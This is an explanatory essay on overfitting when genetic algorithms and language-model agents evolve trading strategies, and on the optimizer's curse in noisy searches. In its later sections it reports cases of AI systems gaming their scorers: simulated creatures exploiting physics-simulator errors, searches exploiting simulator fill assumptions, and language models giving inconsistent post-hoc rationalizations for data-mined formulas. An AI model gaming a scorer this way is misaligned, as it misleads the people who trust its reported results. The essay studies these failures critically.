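A search among similar candidates is far less likely to find one that scores well by chance, although a third of the searches through linear models still ended in a false success. Parity is like the candidates in the first row because it is nearly unrelated to any other feature.

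Seshadri removed arithmetic from the rule language and allowed only comparisons between similar quantities, such as a price and a moving average, so the rules can't test whether a price is even or odd. Leaving out only the modulo operator doesn't always prevent such tests. Cirillo and colleagues gave their search undivided prices, adjustable weights, and the sine and cosine functions. The cosine of π times a price in cents is +1 if the price is even and −1 if it is odd, so a rule can test parity by comparing the cosine with zero. This test needs an almost exact weight, but a slightly different weight produces another rapidly alternating feature that can fit noise just as well.

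A trader could let many rules vote instead of relying on one. Seshadri proposes this but does not test it. Voting helps if the rules make different mistakes, but rules evolved on the same prices tend to fit the same noise. The four identical rules from Seshadri's runs, for example, would be no more useful than one of them.

Evolving each rule on a different year should work better. Even-numbered prices might look good in one year and odd-numbered prices in the next, so votes based on parity would tend to cancel, while votes based on a strong real pattern would mostly agree. A weak real pattern could be lost, because a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 loses money in about 31% of years.

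### Walk-forward testing

*Walk-forward testing* repeats the whole search as time passes, much as a trader would. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits the method to Robert Pardo, who published it in 1992. *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (2024) used it to test forecasting models, with windows that would also suit a genetic algorithm:

1. Run the search on the first 1,000 trading days, and use the next 250 to select a rule.
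2. Trade that rule on the following 250 days and record the results.
3. Move all three windows forward by 250 days, discard the old rule and search again.
4. At the end of the data, join the 250-day test results into one track record.

In this *rolling* version, the training window has a fixed length. In the *anchored* version, the window always starts on the first day and grows, which gives the search more data but keeps old patterns in the window for longer.

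The track record measures the search method, since each window may produce a different rule. If the first search picks a parity rule, that rule earns nothing on average over the next 250 days. The second search may pick a different fluke, which does no better on average. If a method only fits noise, its rules have to profit by chance in one window after another for the method to look good.

With these windows, ten years of prices yield about five years of test results, so the Sharpe ratio still has a standard error of 0.45. The test also covers only one historical sequence of market conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) argues that a strong rise during the test can make a method look better than it is.

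### Purged combinatorial cross-validation

Cross-validation tests a method on each part of the record in turn and trains it on the rest. The *purged combinatorial* version uses many combinations of test periods and removes training days that could leak information. With five years of prices, it might work like this:

1. Divide the record into six blocks of ten months and choose two as the test. There are 15 ways to do this.
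2. Leave a gap before each test block, like the 20-day gap described earlier, so that no training score depends on test prices. This is called *purging*.
3. Remove some training days after each test block as well. This gap, called an *embargo*, matters because indicators on those days still contain test prices.
4. Run the complete search on what remains, then record how the selected rule does on the two test blocks.
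5. Repeat for all 15 combinations. Each block has then served as a test five times, so the results can be joined into five track records, each covering the full five years.

When *k* of *N* blocks are used for testing, the number of track records is *k*/*N* times the number of combinations. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used ten blocks and tested on eight at a time, which gave 45 combinations and 36 track records. It used 21 days each for purging and the embargo. This design left only two blocks for training, or about three and a half years.

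As with the probability of backtest overfitting, the genetic algorithm has to start from scratch in every combination.

Even when this is done properly, the five track records don't amount to 25 years of evidence, because they rearrange the same five years. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) similarly criticizes the procedure that Bailey and colleagues use to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, because its test sets are highly correlated.

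*Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (Arian, Norouzi and Seco, 2024) compared these methods on synthetic prices generated by a known process. The purged combinatorial method limited overfitting best, with a lower probability of backtest overfitting and better deflated Sharpe ratios than ordinary cross-validation or walk-forward testing. Walk-forward testing did worst, and its results varied more over time. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* notes that walk-forward testing is still the industry standard for realistic simulations.

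The result is a good reason to use the combinatorial method for choosing between search designs, but a weaker reason to rely on it for predicting profits. A simulated market follows the same equations throughout, so later blocks are fair training data for a test on earlier ones. In a real market, traders may have removed a pattern halfway through the record. Cross-validation would train on the early years in some combinations and on the late years in others, while a trader today can only use a rule on what comes next. Walk-forward testing always tests a rule on later data, which is closer to the trader's situation, so there is a case for using it as the final check.

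### What the safeguards cost

Any test strict enough to reject most flukes will also reject some real signals. Nikolopoulos measured this by planting a signal in ten years of artificial prices. After any day with a large enough move, the price tended to move in the same direction the next day, by a set fraction of the first move. The search used the first 60% of the data, and the signal counted as detected if the rule it selected was significant on the rest.

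| Share of the move that continues | Moves above 1 standard deviation | Above 2 | Above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| 10% | 64% | 21% | 6% |
| 25% | 100% | 85% | 7% |

About 5% of searches would pass even with no signal, so the test can hardly detect anything in the last column. Moves above three standard deviations occur only about three times in four years of such data, which is too few to distinguish a real pattern from a fluke.

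The safeguards have settings too, and adjusting them on real prices adds trials. Seshadri first subtracted a penalty from the score, but found that this method, though it worked well, was too specific to one scale of returns. He also added a shorter moving average after preliminary runs. A researcher who tries every combination of three length penalties, three block lengths and two selection periods runs 18 versions of the search. If all 18 are worthless and their results are independent, the highest Sharpe ratio among them over five years of walk-forward tests will average about 0.8.

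Adjusting the settings on artificial prices is safer, because the researcher can always generate more of them. The researcher can still overfit, though, by changing the workflow until it passes one particular set of simulations. Nikolopoulos therefore suggests drawing the simulation's settings, such as the strength of the bid-ask bounce, at random from a range. The researcher sees some of the draws during development, and somebody else keeps the others for the final test.

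Testing a search on artificial prices with planted patterns can also show what it is likely to miss. When Chen, Lin and Tsao planted linear patterns, in which each return depended directly on earlier returns or shocks, the evolved rules beat buy-and-hold in 71% to 99% of the series. With two purely nonlinear patterns, the rules beat it only about half the time and earned significantly less on average. If that search found nothing in real prices, the result would be reasonable evidence against a strong linear pattern, but not against a nonlinear one.

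## Do language models that evolve trading code overfit less?

Most of the searches described so far made new rules by randomly cutting and splicing old ones. Newer systems use a language model instead, in the hope that one trained on finance textbooks will propose fewer senseless rules. It probably does, but published results don't show that it overfits less. In the most detailed study, an evolved Bitcoin strategy's daily profit fell by half on new data, and the main argument that its gains weren't luck is much weaker than it looks. Language models also add a problem, because their training text may describe what happened in the test period.

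### How the loop works

The usual design follows AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve algorithms. Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MadEvolve*, adapted the idea to trading. One round of their search works as follows:

1. The program picks a parent strategy from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, including the current best.
2. It puts their code and the parent's results into a prompt for a language model.
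3. The model returns either a patch to a few lines (about 70% of the time) or a complete rewrite of the part it is allowed to change.
4. A backtest scores the new code.
5. The program stores the result, and high scorers become parents in later rounds.

Language models that evolve trading code differ from Allen and Karjalainen's algorithm only in how they generate new rules. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, treat genetic programming and language models as two ways of producing variation within the same evolutionary loop. With either method, the search still selects some rules that performed well by luck and builds new rules from them.

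Some systems also pass on written lessons. *QuantEvolve* (Yun, Lee and Jeon, 2025) describes a system in which one language-model agent writes a hypothesis about the market, a second group of agents turns it into code and backtests it, and a third writes down what the result seems to show. Later generations receive these notes, so a lucky result can influence new rules through the notes as well as through inherited code. If a rule with a volume filter does well by chance, a note that volume filters help could lead the model to add them to rules that share no code with the first one.

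### Better proposals or better stories?

Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that "agentic loops do research, not just search", because a language model can draw on economics and on strategies already studied. If so, more of the rules it proposes should have some merit, and a rule that passes any later test would be more likely to be good. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 rules were good, and about five good rules and 22 worthless ones passed the two-year holdout. If a language model raised the number of good rules to 200, about 20 good ones and 18 worthless ones would pass.

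Testing fewer candidates reduces overfitting only modestly. A full run of Allen and Karjalainen's algorithm scored up to 25,500 rules, while the MadEvolve search that was allowed to change the most scored 743. On five years of pure noise, this difference lowers the expected best Sharpe ratio from about 1.8 to 1.4, because the expected best score grows slowly with the number of trials.

But language models could still overfit, because free-form code can express almost any chance pattern. MadEvolve's search for better forecasts started with three features and ended with 77, including candle shapes, trading volume and the time of day. A language model is unlikely to suggest, unprompted, a rule based on whether the price is odd or even, but a combination of 77 plausible features that fits by chance is harder to spot than such a rule.

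Language models can also supply a reason for whatever the search finds. *QuantaAlpha* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case, in which the system combined an idea about speculation by small investors with one about buying by institutions. The resulting formula ranks shares by the product of two quantities: the correlation between a share's daily returns and changes in its volume over 20 days, and its average move between open and close over five days.

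The model's hypothesis called for separate signals for institutions and small investors, with weights that change with market volatility, but the formula contains no measure of volatility and no data on who was trading. The explanation is also inconsistent. The description of the formula treats the average move between open and close as a sign of institutional activity, while the later recommendations use it to measure attention from small investors. The system did reject the formula for direct use after results showed that it increased both returns and losses.

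Yun and colleagues, as quoted by Kvasiuk and colleagues, say they have not checked whether their system's hypotheses reflect established theories or are "post-hoc rationalizations for data-mined patterns".

In MadEvolve, 40% of the changes proposed by Gemini 3 Pro raised the backtest score above the parent strategy's, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. A high success rate doesn't show that the changes were sensible, because random changes can also raise the score. In the earlier example with 32 cells of pure noise, switching the bet in a randomly chosen cell would initially raise the score about half the time.

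A fairer test would give random mutation and a language model the same building blocks, data and number of trials, then compare how much performance their best rules lose on new data. Neither MadEvolve nor EvoQuantLab, a system described below, includes this test. The difference may be smaller than the designs suggest. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which simply sampling many programs from a language model did as well as elaborate evolution on some tasks. Those tasks had exact scores, though, so the result may not carry over to trading.

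### Evolving a Bitcoin strategy

Kvasiuk and colleagues started with a simple strategy that forecasts Bitcoin's price from three moving averages of recent returns. Every minute, it sets a target Bitcoin holding and places a limit order to move towards it. They fitted the forecasts on data from 2022 and 2023, scored every candidate strategy on 2024, and tested the winners on 1 January to 10 October 2025. The 2024 results are in-sample because the search used them to choose strategies, although the researchers call 2024 the validation year.

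They ran separate searches that could change different parts of the strategy:

| Part evolved | Profit, 2024 | Profit, 2025 | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | $83,000 | $47,000 | 4.81 | 3.82 |
| Target holding | $533,000 | $271,000 | 4.83 | 4.45 |
| Order placement | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | 6.49 | 5.12 |
| Both | $973,000 | $473,000 | 6.51 | 5.11 |
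| Both, plus forecasting features | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | 8.85 | 5.65 |

These profits are after fees and an estimate of *market impact*, the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price.

The joint search in the last row, which had the most freedom, produced the highest Sharpe ratio in both years, but its ratio also fell the most from 2024 to 2025. Its profit per day fell by about half, while the baseline's fell by 27%. It earned 22 times as much as the baseline in 2024 and about 15 times as much in 2025. We would expect this from a search that found some real improvement, at least in the simulator, and also fitted some noise. At one point during the run, the strategy with the best 2024 score would have lost money in 2025.

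The search that evolved only the forecasts is a clearer warning. Its 77 features raised the share of price variation that the forecasts explained from 0.17% to 0.34% on the 2025 data. When Kvasiuk and colleagues used these forecasts in the original strategy, it made 2.5 times the baseline's profit in 2024 but only 0.59 times the baseline's profit in 2025.

They explain that the new forecasts were about five times as large as the old ones, so the settings that turned forecasts into trades no longer suited them. They retuned eight of these settings on the 2024 data for both the old and the new forecasts. The new forecasts then earned $160,000 in 2025, and the old ones $103,000.

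Bad settings can't fully explain the earlier loss of profit, because the strategy used the same settings in 2024 and did well. After retuning, the version with evolved forecasts made more money in 2025, but it did so by taking more risk. Both versions had a Sharpe ratio of 4.15, so its return per unit of risk was no higher. Its largest fall from a peak was $88,000, compared with $17,000 for the other version.

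Kvasiuk and colleagues also report that language models overfitted when given too much freedom. In early pilot runs, the evolved strategies did very well on the search data but failed on new data. They then limited each program to about 15 to 20 adjustable numbers and penalised any that exceeded the limit. The limit was sensible, but if they noticed the failures on 2025 data, the test year had already influenced the design.

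### How strong is the case against luck?

*P-hacking* means trying many analyses and reporting the one that looks significant. Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that p-hacking can't explain their results. They imagine a search in which every trial is as good as the baseline apart from luck, so each trial's 2024 profit is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the baseline's $82,600.

The curve's standard deviation is $17,200, calculated by dividing the baseline's profit by its Sharpe ratio. The best of 335 draws from this curve should average at most about $141,000. The joint search made $1.85 million, which is 103 standard deviations above the baseline. In 2025, its profit was 45 standard deviations above the baseline.

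This calculation uses the baseline's noise to judge the evolved strategy, although the evolved strategy traded about 15 times as much. Larger bets produce larger lucky gains as well as larger losses. Under the paper's cost formula, enlarging the baseline's trades to match the evolved strategy's volume would have earned roughly $540,000 in 2024, which is about 27 standard deviations above the original baseline, without any new trading idea.

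Sharpe ratios allow a fairer comparison, because multiplying every bet by 15 doesn't change them if we ignore market impact. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so the joint search's 8.85 is about four standard errors above the baseline's 4.81. If 743 independent trials all had a true ratio of 4.81, the best measured ratio would reach 8.85 about 2% of the time.

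That would still be fairly strong evidence if the trials had been independent. Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that dependence between trials makes their test stricter, since near-copies offer fewer chances of a lucky result. But in an evolutionary search, each strategy builds on the luckiest ones so far, so dependence can also make it easier to fit noise. In the example with 32 cells, 33 dependent trials fit noise as well as 150,000 independent ones.

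Results from 2025 are better evidence, provided that nobody used them to shape the search. The joint search raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.82 to 5.65, but over 283 days each figure has a standard error of about 1.1. The gain would be about 1.1 times its own standard error if the two strategies' returns were independent, and about twice its standard error if they had a correlation of 0.7. The other searches also improved the ratio, but they aren't separate confirmations because they all started from the same baseline and used the same 283 days.

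The evolved strategies also earned 1.2 to 2.9 times as much in 2025 as the baseline would have with its bets scaled up to match. Because this comparison accounts for bet size, it is evidence of a real improvement within the simulator, though it depends on the formula for market impact.

A second experiment shows that profit alone can mislead. Kvasiuk and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to improve the same baseline over 200 rounds. Its best strategy earned $340,000 in 2025, about seven times the baseline's profit, but its Sharpe ratio was 3.54, slightly lower than the baseline's. When they repeated the search with a slightly different prompt, profit rose by less than half, so each prompt a researcher tries counts as another trial.

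### What the shared simulator leaves untested

All these results depend on one simulator and one source of prices. The baseline's Sharpe ratio of about 4 is suspiciously high for a strategy based on three moving averages. Kvasiuk and colleagues attribute their unusually accurate forecasts to the price data, which combine several exchanges and contain patterns that don't exist on any single one. For example, if the data switched between exchanges with slightly different prices, the combined price would bounce up and down. A strategy could predict these movements but not profit from them, as with the bid-ask bounce.

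The simulator also fills a limit buy order completely whenever the price falls below the limit during that minute. This assumption matters most for the search that evolved order placement, which produced the largest profit. Its best strategy traded $10.3 billion in 2024, or about $19,500 a minute on average.

The language models could change only marked sections of the strategy's code, so they could not edit the simulator, but the search could still have exploited its assumptions. Kvasiuk and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their results don't transfer directly to live trading. However, they also call their arguments against p-hacking conclusive, which is too strong given how they measured the noise.

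### Systems with more safeguards

Han and colleagues built more checks into QuantaAlpha, which evolves formulas for ranking Chinese shares. It evolves whole research attempts, from hypothesis to backtest. To mutate an attempt, a language model looks for the step most responsible for a poor result and rewrites it. Crossover combines parts of several successful attempts.

Each new formula must pass three checks. A language model compares it with the hypothesis and the code, a length limit excludes very long formulas, and a similarity test rejects near-copies of existing ones. Removing any check made results worse. The language model's check can still miss a lot, as the formula about institutions and small investors shows.

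QuantaAlpha used data from 2016 to 2021 for training and validation, and 2022 to 2025 for testing. A separate program combined about 150 of its formulas into one strategy. With GPT-5.2, the strategy beat an index of 300 large Chinese companies by 4.68% a year after trading costs. The average correlation between its forecasts and the returns that followed was 0.047. The abstract gives a return of 27.75% and a correlation of 0.15, which don't match the paper's results table.

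The lower figures are more plausible and still encouraging, but they don't establish that the strategy is profitable. Its equivalent of a Sharpe ratio, measured against the index, was 0.65, about 1.3 standard errors above zero over four years. Two other systems using the same language model did worse, returning 3.58% and 1.11%. But three ordinary neural networks earned between 5.2% and 6.8%, so the results don't show that evolving formulas with a language model is better than fitting a network directly.

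In *EvoQuantLab* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the language model has a smaller role. It suggests economic ideas and building blocks, while ordinary genetic programming evolves the formulas. Each formula's score is its worst result across several stretches of data, minus a penalty for complexity. Each cycle is followed by a review for signs of overfitting, and the rules for the next cycle are changed accordingly. A full search called the language model only 50 times.

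The review repeats the search on shuffled data with the same number of trials, which is the most direct safeguard discussed earlier. It also compares complex formulas with simpler ones. In one case, it rejected a 20-part formula that scored 5.487 because a simpler version scored 5.496.

Even with these checks, performance fell by about half on new data. Yang and colleagues picked the formula with the best development score in each market, then tested it without changes:

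| Market | Sharpe ratio, search data | Sharpe ratio, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| Chinese shares | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| American shares | 5.2 | 2.5 |

EvoQuantLab's ratios stayed positive in all three markets, and some rival systems did worse. When Yang and colleagues ran QuantaAlpha on the Chinese shares, the ratio of its best formula fell from 4.1 to −0.1. But the tests on new data lasted only 10 to 15 weeks, so each ratio has a standard error of about 2. EvoQuantLab's average ratio across the three markets, 2.5, is about two standard errors above zero if the markets are independent. Its lead over the best rival that chose among several formulas is only about 1.4 standard errors.

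The headline returns need similar caution because they are annualized from short tests. Yang and colleagues report 21.3% a year for American shares, based on a gain of 6.2% over three and a half months, before trading costs. Their figure of 37.9% a year for cryptocurrencies is based on a gain of 7.2% in ten weeks, after costs.

QuantEvolve relies on diversity instead. Yun and colleagues sort strategies into a grid by type, trading frequency, risk and return, and keep the best strategy in each cell. This stops one family of lucky strategies from taking over the population, as the parity test could in an ordinary genetic algorithm. But each cell still keeps its luckiest strategy, and past returns help decide which cell a strategy goes in. The coding agents may also backtest and revise a strategy several times before it enters the grid, so counting only finished strategies would miss many trials.

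According to Kvasiuk and colleagues, QuantEvolve reached Sharpe ratios above 1.5 on held-out data. Its designers tested it on only six shares and two futures contracts and warn that its strategies may result from data snooping.

### A catalogue with no failures

All these studies depend on honest records, which are harder to keep when software generates and discards rules by the thousand. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (Yufeng He, 2026) checked the surviving files of a project that used language models to search for share-trading signals. The project's catalogue of 1,837 signals was described as an out-of-sample validation set. None of the signals had lost money on the new data, which seemed to show that the search had found real patterns.

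The program had deleted every signal with a zero or negative out-of-sample Sharpe ratio before saving the catalogue. An intermediate file, which may itself have been incomplete, contained 2,016 signals. Of these, 368 (about 18%) had negative results, and none of the 368 appeared in the catalogue.

He's audit also found a misleading comparison between two versions of the search. The average Sharpe ratio was 2.43 for a group of 20 specialised agents and 2.23 for a simpler system. The second figure averaged all the signals that the simpler system had kept, while the first averaged only the best signal from each round, which would make almost any search look better.

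To get a fairer picture, the audit tested a separate list of 1,047 signals from the project on 40 Chinese shares in 2024 and 2025, and kept every result. Of the 923 that produced a score, 671 correlated positively with later returns and 252 negatively. Because the signals overlap, they aren't 923 independent tests, so the positive majority is weaker evidence against chance than it looks. Ranking shares by trading volume gave a correlation of 0.023, compared with a median of 0.015 for the signals. The comparison is rough because some signals covered fewer days, but it gives little reason to think the language models found something new.

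The audit covers only one project and doesn't show that other systems have the same faults, but the error would be easy to make elsewhere. A programmer might reasonably delete failed signals to keep a catalogue useful for traders, and somebody else might later use that catalogue to judge how well the search works.

### When the model remembers the market

A genetic algorithm that starts from random trees has no information about the test period unless somebody supplies it, but a language model may have learned about that period in training. A model trained in 2024, for example, may contain information about how particular shares moved between 2018 and 2020. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this *parametric look-ahead bias* because the information is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

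*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares soared in July 2020 after it announced a $765 million loan from the US government. If a model is now given that headline and asked whether the shares will rise, it could answer correctly from memory rather than judgement. Testing on a holdout period doesn't prevent this if the model's training text covers that period.

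The same study measured how strongly Llama 3.3 seemed to have memorized outcomes. The measure was clearly positive for events before the model's training data ended in December 2023, then fell to almost zero for the following year. A general change in the markets could not easily explain why the drop came exactly then.

*Profit Mirage* (2025) examined how much language models' memory of market history inflates the performance of trading agents. It retested several agents on data from after the release of their language models, and even the best one's performance fell by 50%. Memory is a likely cause, but ordinary overfitting or a change in the market could also explain the fall. The study therefore also trained models on financial data from the test period to see how the added memory affected the results. It concludes that the agents mostly repeat history they have learned.

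*DatedGPT* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison by training a series of language models from scratch, each on text from before a different cut-off year. This separates the part of a forecast that was available at the time from the part that depended on later text. It found that look-ahead added 26.4 basis points (with a t-statistic of about 11) for its own models trained to follow instructions, and 12.2 for a second family of models. A third family showed no such effect, but it also forecast poorly overall.

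These studies mostly tested models that make forecasts or trading decisions directly. An evolved rule, by contrast, sees only market data once the language model has written the code. The model's memory can still affect which rules it proposes, just as hindsight can influence a human researcher. This leak is probably smaller, and smaller still for a rule that trades Bitcoin every minute, because knowing how the year went is little help in predicting the next ten minutes.

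A language model's memory of past markets could matter more in QuantaAlpha. Han and colleagues say that the Chinese market shifted from large companies to smaller, more fashionable ones in 2023, and that their system did well because it had found signals based on overnight price gaps. But the language models they used came out long after 2023, so the training text may have described that shift. The rival systems used the same models and did badly that year, which suggests that memory alone wasn't enough. The test still can't show whether QuantaAlpha would have found those signals with a model from 2021.

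Several methods can reduce the leak, but each has a drawback. Hiding company names and dates removes obvious clues, though *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* warns that subtler ones remain. Li and colleagues instead use a prompt designed to bring out what a model has memorized, then reduce the influence of that material on its answers. With this method, the correlation between the rankings of 11 models before and after their training cut-offs rose from 0.78 to 0.85, a small change for so few models.

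Testing only on data from after the model's training cut-off avoids the problem completely, but leaves very little data. If the training text ended a year ago, the standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1. Waiting longer improves the test, but by then better models will be available, with later cut-offs and almost no clean data. Training a model only on older text, as *DatedGPT* does, allows a longer test, but it is expensive and limits the researcher to models built for that purpose.

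## What does this teach about other systems that optimise a noisy score?

Trading rules are an extreme case of a common problem. When a search keeps the highest-scoring candidate and the scores contain error, the winner's score is probably too high. This happens when a company chooses between projects, and when researchers tune an image classifier or train a language model. The damage depends on the ratio of the errors to the real differences between candidates. That ratio is often much smaller in machine learning than in markets, so luck does less harm there. Flaws in the scorer are harder to fix, because more data of the same kind doesn't remove them.

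### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an executive asks analysts to estimate the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the analysts are right on average, the executive should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, gave this effect its name. To see why it happens, write each candidate's score as

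score = true value + error

where the error averages zero for every candidate. Call the candidate with the highest score the winner, and the one with the highest true value the best.

1. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's score.
2. The winner's true value is at most as high as the best candidate's true value.
3. Error is score minus true value, so the winner's error is at least as large as the best candidate's error.

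The truly best candidate's error averages zero, because the scores had no influence on which candidate is best. The highest-scoring candidate scores at least as high without being better, so its error averages at least zero, and more than zero if luck can change which candidate wins. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, even if the errors are correlated, but it assumes a list of candidates fixed in advance, which a genetic algorithm doesn't have.

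For equally good candidates, the average bias is the expected largest draw calculated earlier for worthless rules. With 30 candidates, it is about two standard deviations of the error, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the subject. When candidates really differ, the bias is smaller. Smith and Winkler simulated three candidates with evenly spaced true values, though their first figures were wrong and made the bias seem to shrink too quickly. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction*, and are in standard deviations of the error:

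| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance that the winner is the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Evolved trading rules belong near the top of this table, because the differences between them are usually small compared with the error in a five-year backtest.

### What is a high score worth?

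Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with an estimate of how common good candidates are. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of evolved rules follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and the error follows one with standard deviation σ. If a rule has score *s*, the probability that its true value is *v* is proportional to

e^(−v²/2τ²) · e^(−(s − v)²/2σ²)

The first factor is small when *v* is far from zero, since very good rules are rare. The second is small when *v* is far from the score, since large errors are rare too. Their product peaks where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

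v/τ² = (s − v)/σ²

which gives v = s · τ²/(τ² + σ²). The product is itself a bell curve, so this peak is also the expected true value. The fraction is the one that Jensen and colleagues used to shrink published returns.

With the earlier values for evolved rules, τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.45, the shrinkage factor τ²/(τ² + σ²) is about 0.165, so a selected rule with a score of 2.0 has an expected true ratio of 0.33. The true ratio has a standard deviation of 0.18 around that value, so the chance that it is above 1 is about one in 8,000.

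The formula doesn't include the number of rules tried, so it shrinks the higher score from a longer search by the same fraction. Under these assumptions, the best of 1,000 independent rules would have an expected score of 1.6 and an expected true ratio of 0.26. The best of 25,500 would have an expected score of 2.0 and an expected true ratio of 0.33, so searching 25 times as many rules adds 0.4 to the score and about 0.07 to the true ratio.

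The weakness of this method is that nobody knows τ. If it were 0.1, the rule that scored 2.0 would have an expected true ratio of 0.09, and if it were 0.5, the figure would be 1.1. Readers fairly raised this objection in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A researcher can estimate τ from the scores themselves with a hierarchical model. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler took this approach and that another paper did much the same a year later. For trading rules, though, τ is hard to estimate, because the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.49 if τ is 0.2 and 0.45 if every rule is worthless. Telling these apart takes scores from several hundred independent rules, including the ones that failed.

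Shrinking the scores leaves their ranking unchanged if they are all equally uncertain, but can reverse it if some are more reliable than others. Suppose one rule has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over 20 years and another has 1.5 over three years. With τ = 0.2, their expected true ratios are 0.44 and 0.16, so a search that ranks rules by raw score would choose the one with the lower expected true ratio.

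### When a few errors are very large

The bell curve makes very large errors almost impossible, which is optimistic. One enormous trade can produce most of a strategy's profit, and one misplaced decimal point in the price data can do the same. Suppose that 99% of rules have the usual error of 0.45, but the other 1% have an error with a standard deviation of 3, and nobody can tell which rules these are. The expected true ratios then change as follows:

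| Score | Expected true ratio, bell-curve error | Expected true ratio, 1% with large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 3.0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Up to a score of about 1.5, a higher score indicates a better rule. Above that, the rule is most likely one of the 1%, in which case its score is almost entirely luck.

In this situation, testing more rules can make the result worse. Among ten rules, usually none has a large error, and the winner's expected true ratio is about 0.12. Among 1,000 rules, about ten have large errors, and one of them will almost certainly win with a score of around 4.6. Its expected true ratio is about 0.02, hardly better than that of a rule picked at random. This can happen when the errors have heavier tails than the true values, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values. A score far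 above all the others is then a reason to look for a mistake.

### Luck and flaws in the scorer

So far, the error has been random. A score can also be wrong in the same direction every time:

score = true value + scorer's flaw + luck

A rule that scored well only by luck will usually do worse on new data. But if its high score came from a flaw in the scorer, it will still score well on new data when the same scorer is used. The simulator described earlier, which charges too little for each trade, has this kind of flaw.

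Evolution is good at finding such flaws. *The many ways AIs behave badly* summarises first-hand accounts collected by researchers in artificial life and evolutionary computation. In one, simulated creatures evolved to move fast through virtual water. Some of them twitched their body parts so quickly that small errors in the physics simulator added up, giving them free energy to propel themselves.

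The same creatures would probably have swum just as fast in a new part of the virtual water, because this result did not come from a short or noisy test. To expose the problem, the researchers would have had to watch how the creatures moved, use a more accurate simulator, or build a creature and put it in real water. Calling both failures "overfitting" hides this difference.

### The tank story

The most popular story about this kind of failure is probably untrue. In a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, army researchers trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly classified 100 held-out photographs, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story illustrates how a test can miss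 this problem when the held-out photographs have the same fault as the training ones.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, going back to 1992, and finds no primary source for it. The versions contradict one another about details such as whether the network was distinguishing American tanks from Russian ones, and whether the clue was the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The story probably began with a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about what such a network *might* have learned.

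In a similar story, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The story is half true, because the researchers trained that classifier badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, but real cases exist. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a 2018 study of a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. A made-up example such as the parity rule can explain how an error could happen, but it is not evidence of how often it happens. Estimating that requires studies that count both failures and successes.

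### Reusing test data

Machine-learning researchers often tune their models on the same test data for years, which ought to cause the problem described earlier for trading holdouts. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how severe it can be. The experiment used 20,000 rows of random data, each with 10,000 variables and a label decided by coin flip, split equally into training and holdout sets. A simulated analyst picked the variables that correlated most strongly with the label in the training set, kept those that also correlated with it in the holdout set, and combined their votes to predict the label.

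With 500 variables, the vote was right about 63% of the time on both sets, although no method can do better than 50% on coin flips. A chance correlation of 0.015 in each of 500 independent variables is enough to produce 63%, even though one such variable alone would be right only 50.6% of the time.

Their solution, called *Thresholdout*, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
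2. The program compares its value on the training set with its value on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout value with some random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold.

Thresholdout borrows from *differential privacy*, a way of publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's data. An analyst can't fit the quirks of individual rows without learning them. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the variables a weak real link to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

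Thresholdout would be much less useful for trading. Its guarantee requires independent samples from a single distribution (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*), whereas markets change. Thresholdout also needs a lot of data. The experiment used a threshold of 4 percentage points. A check with that tolerance couldn't distinguish a coin flip from the earlier parity rule when it was right on 53% of days, even though that accuracy gave it a Sharpe ratio of 1.0.

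### Why benchmarks held up

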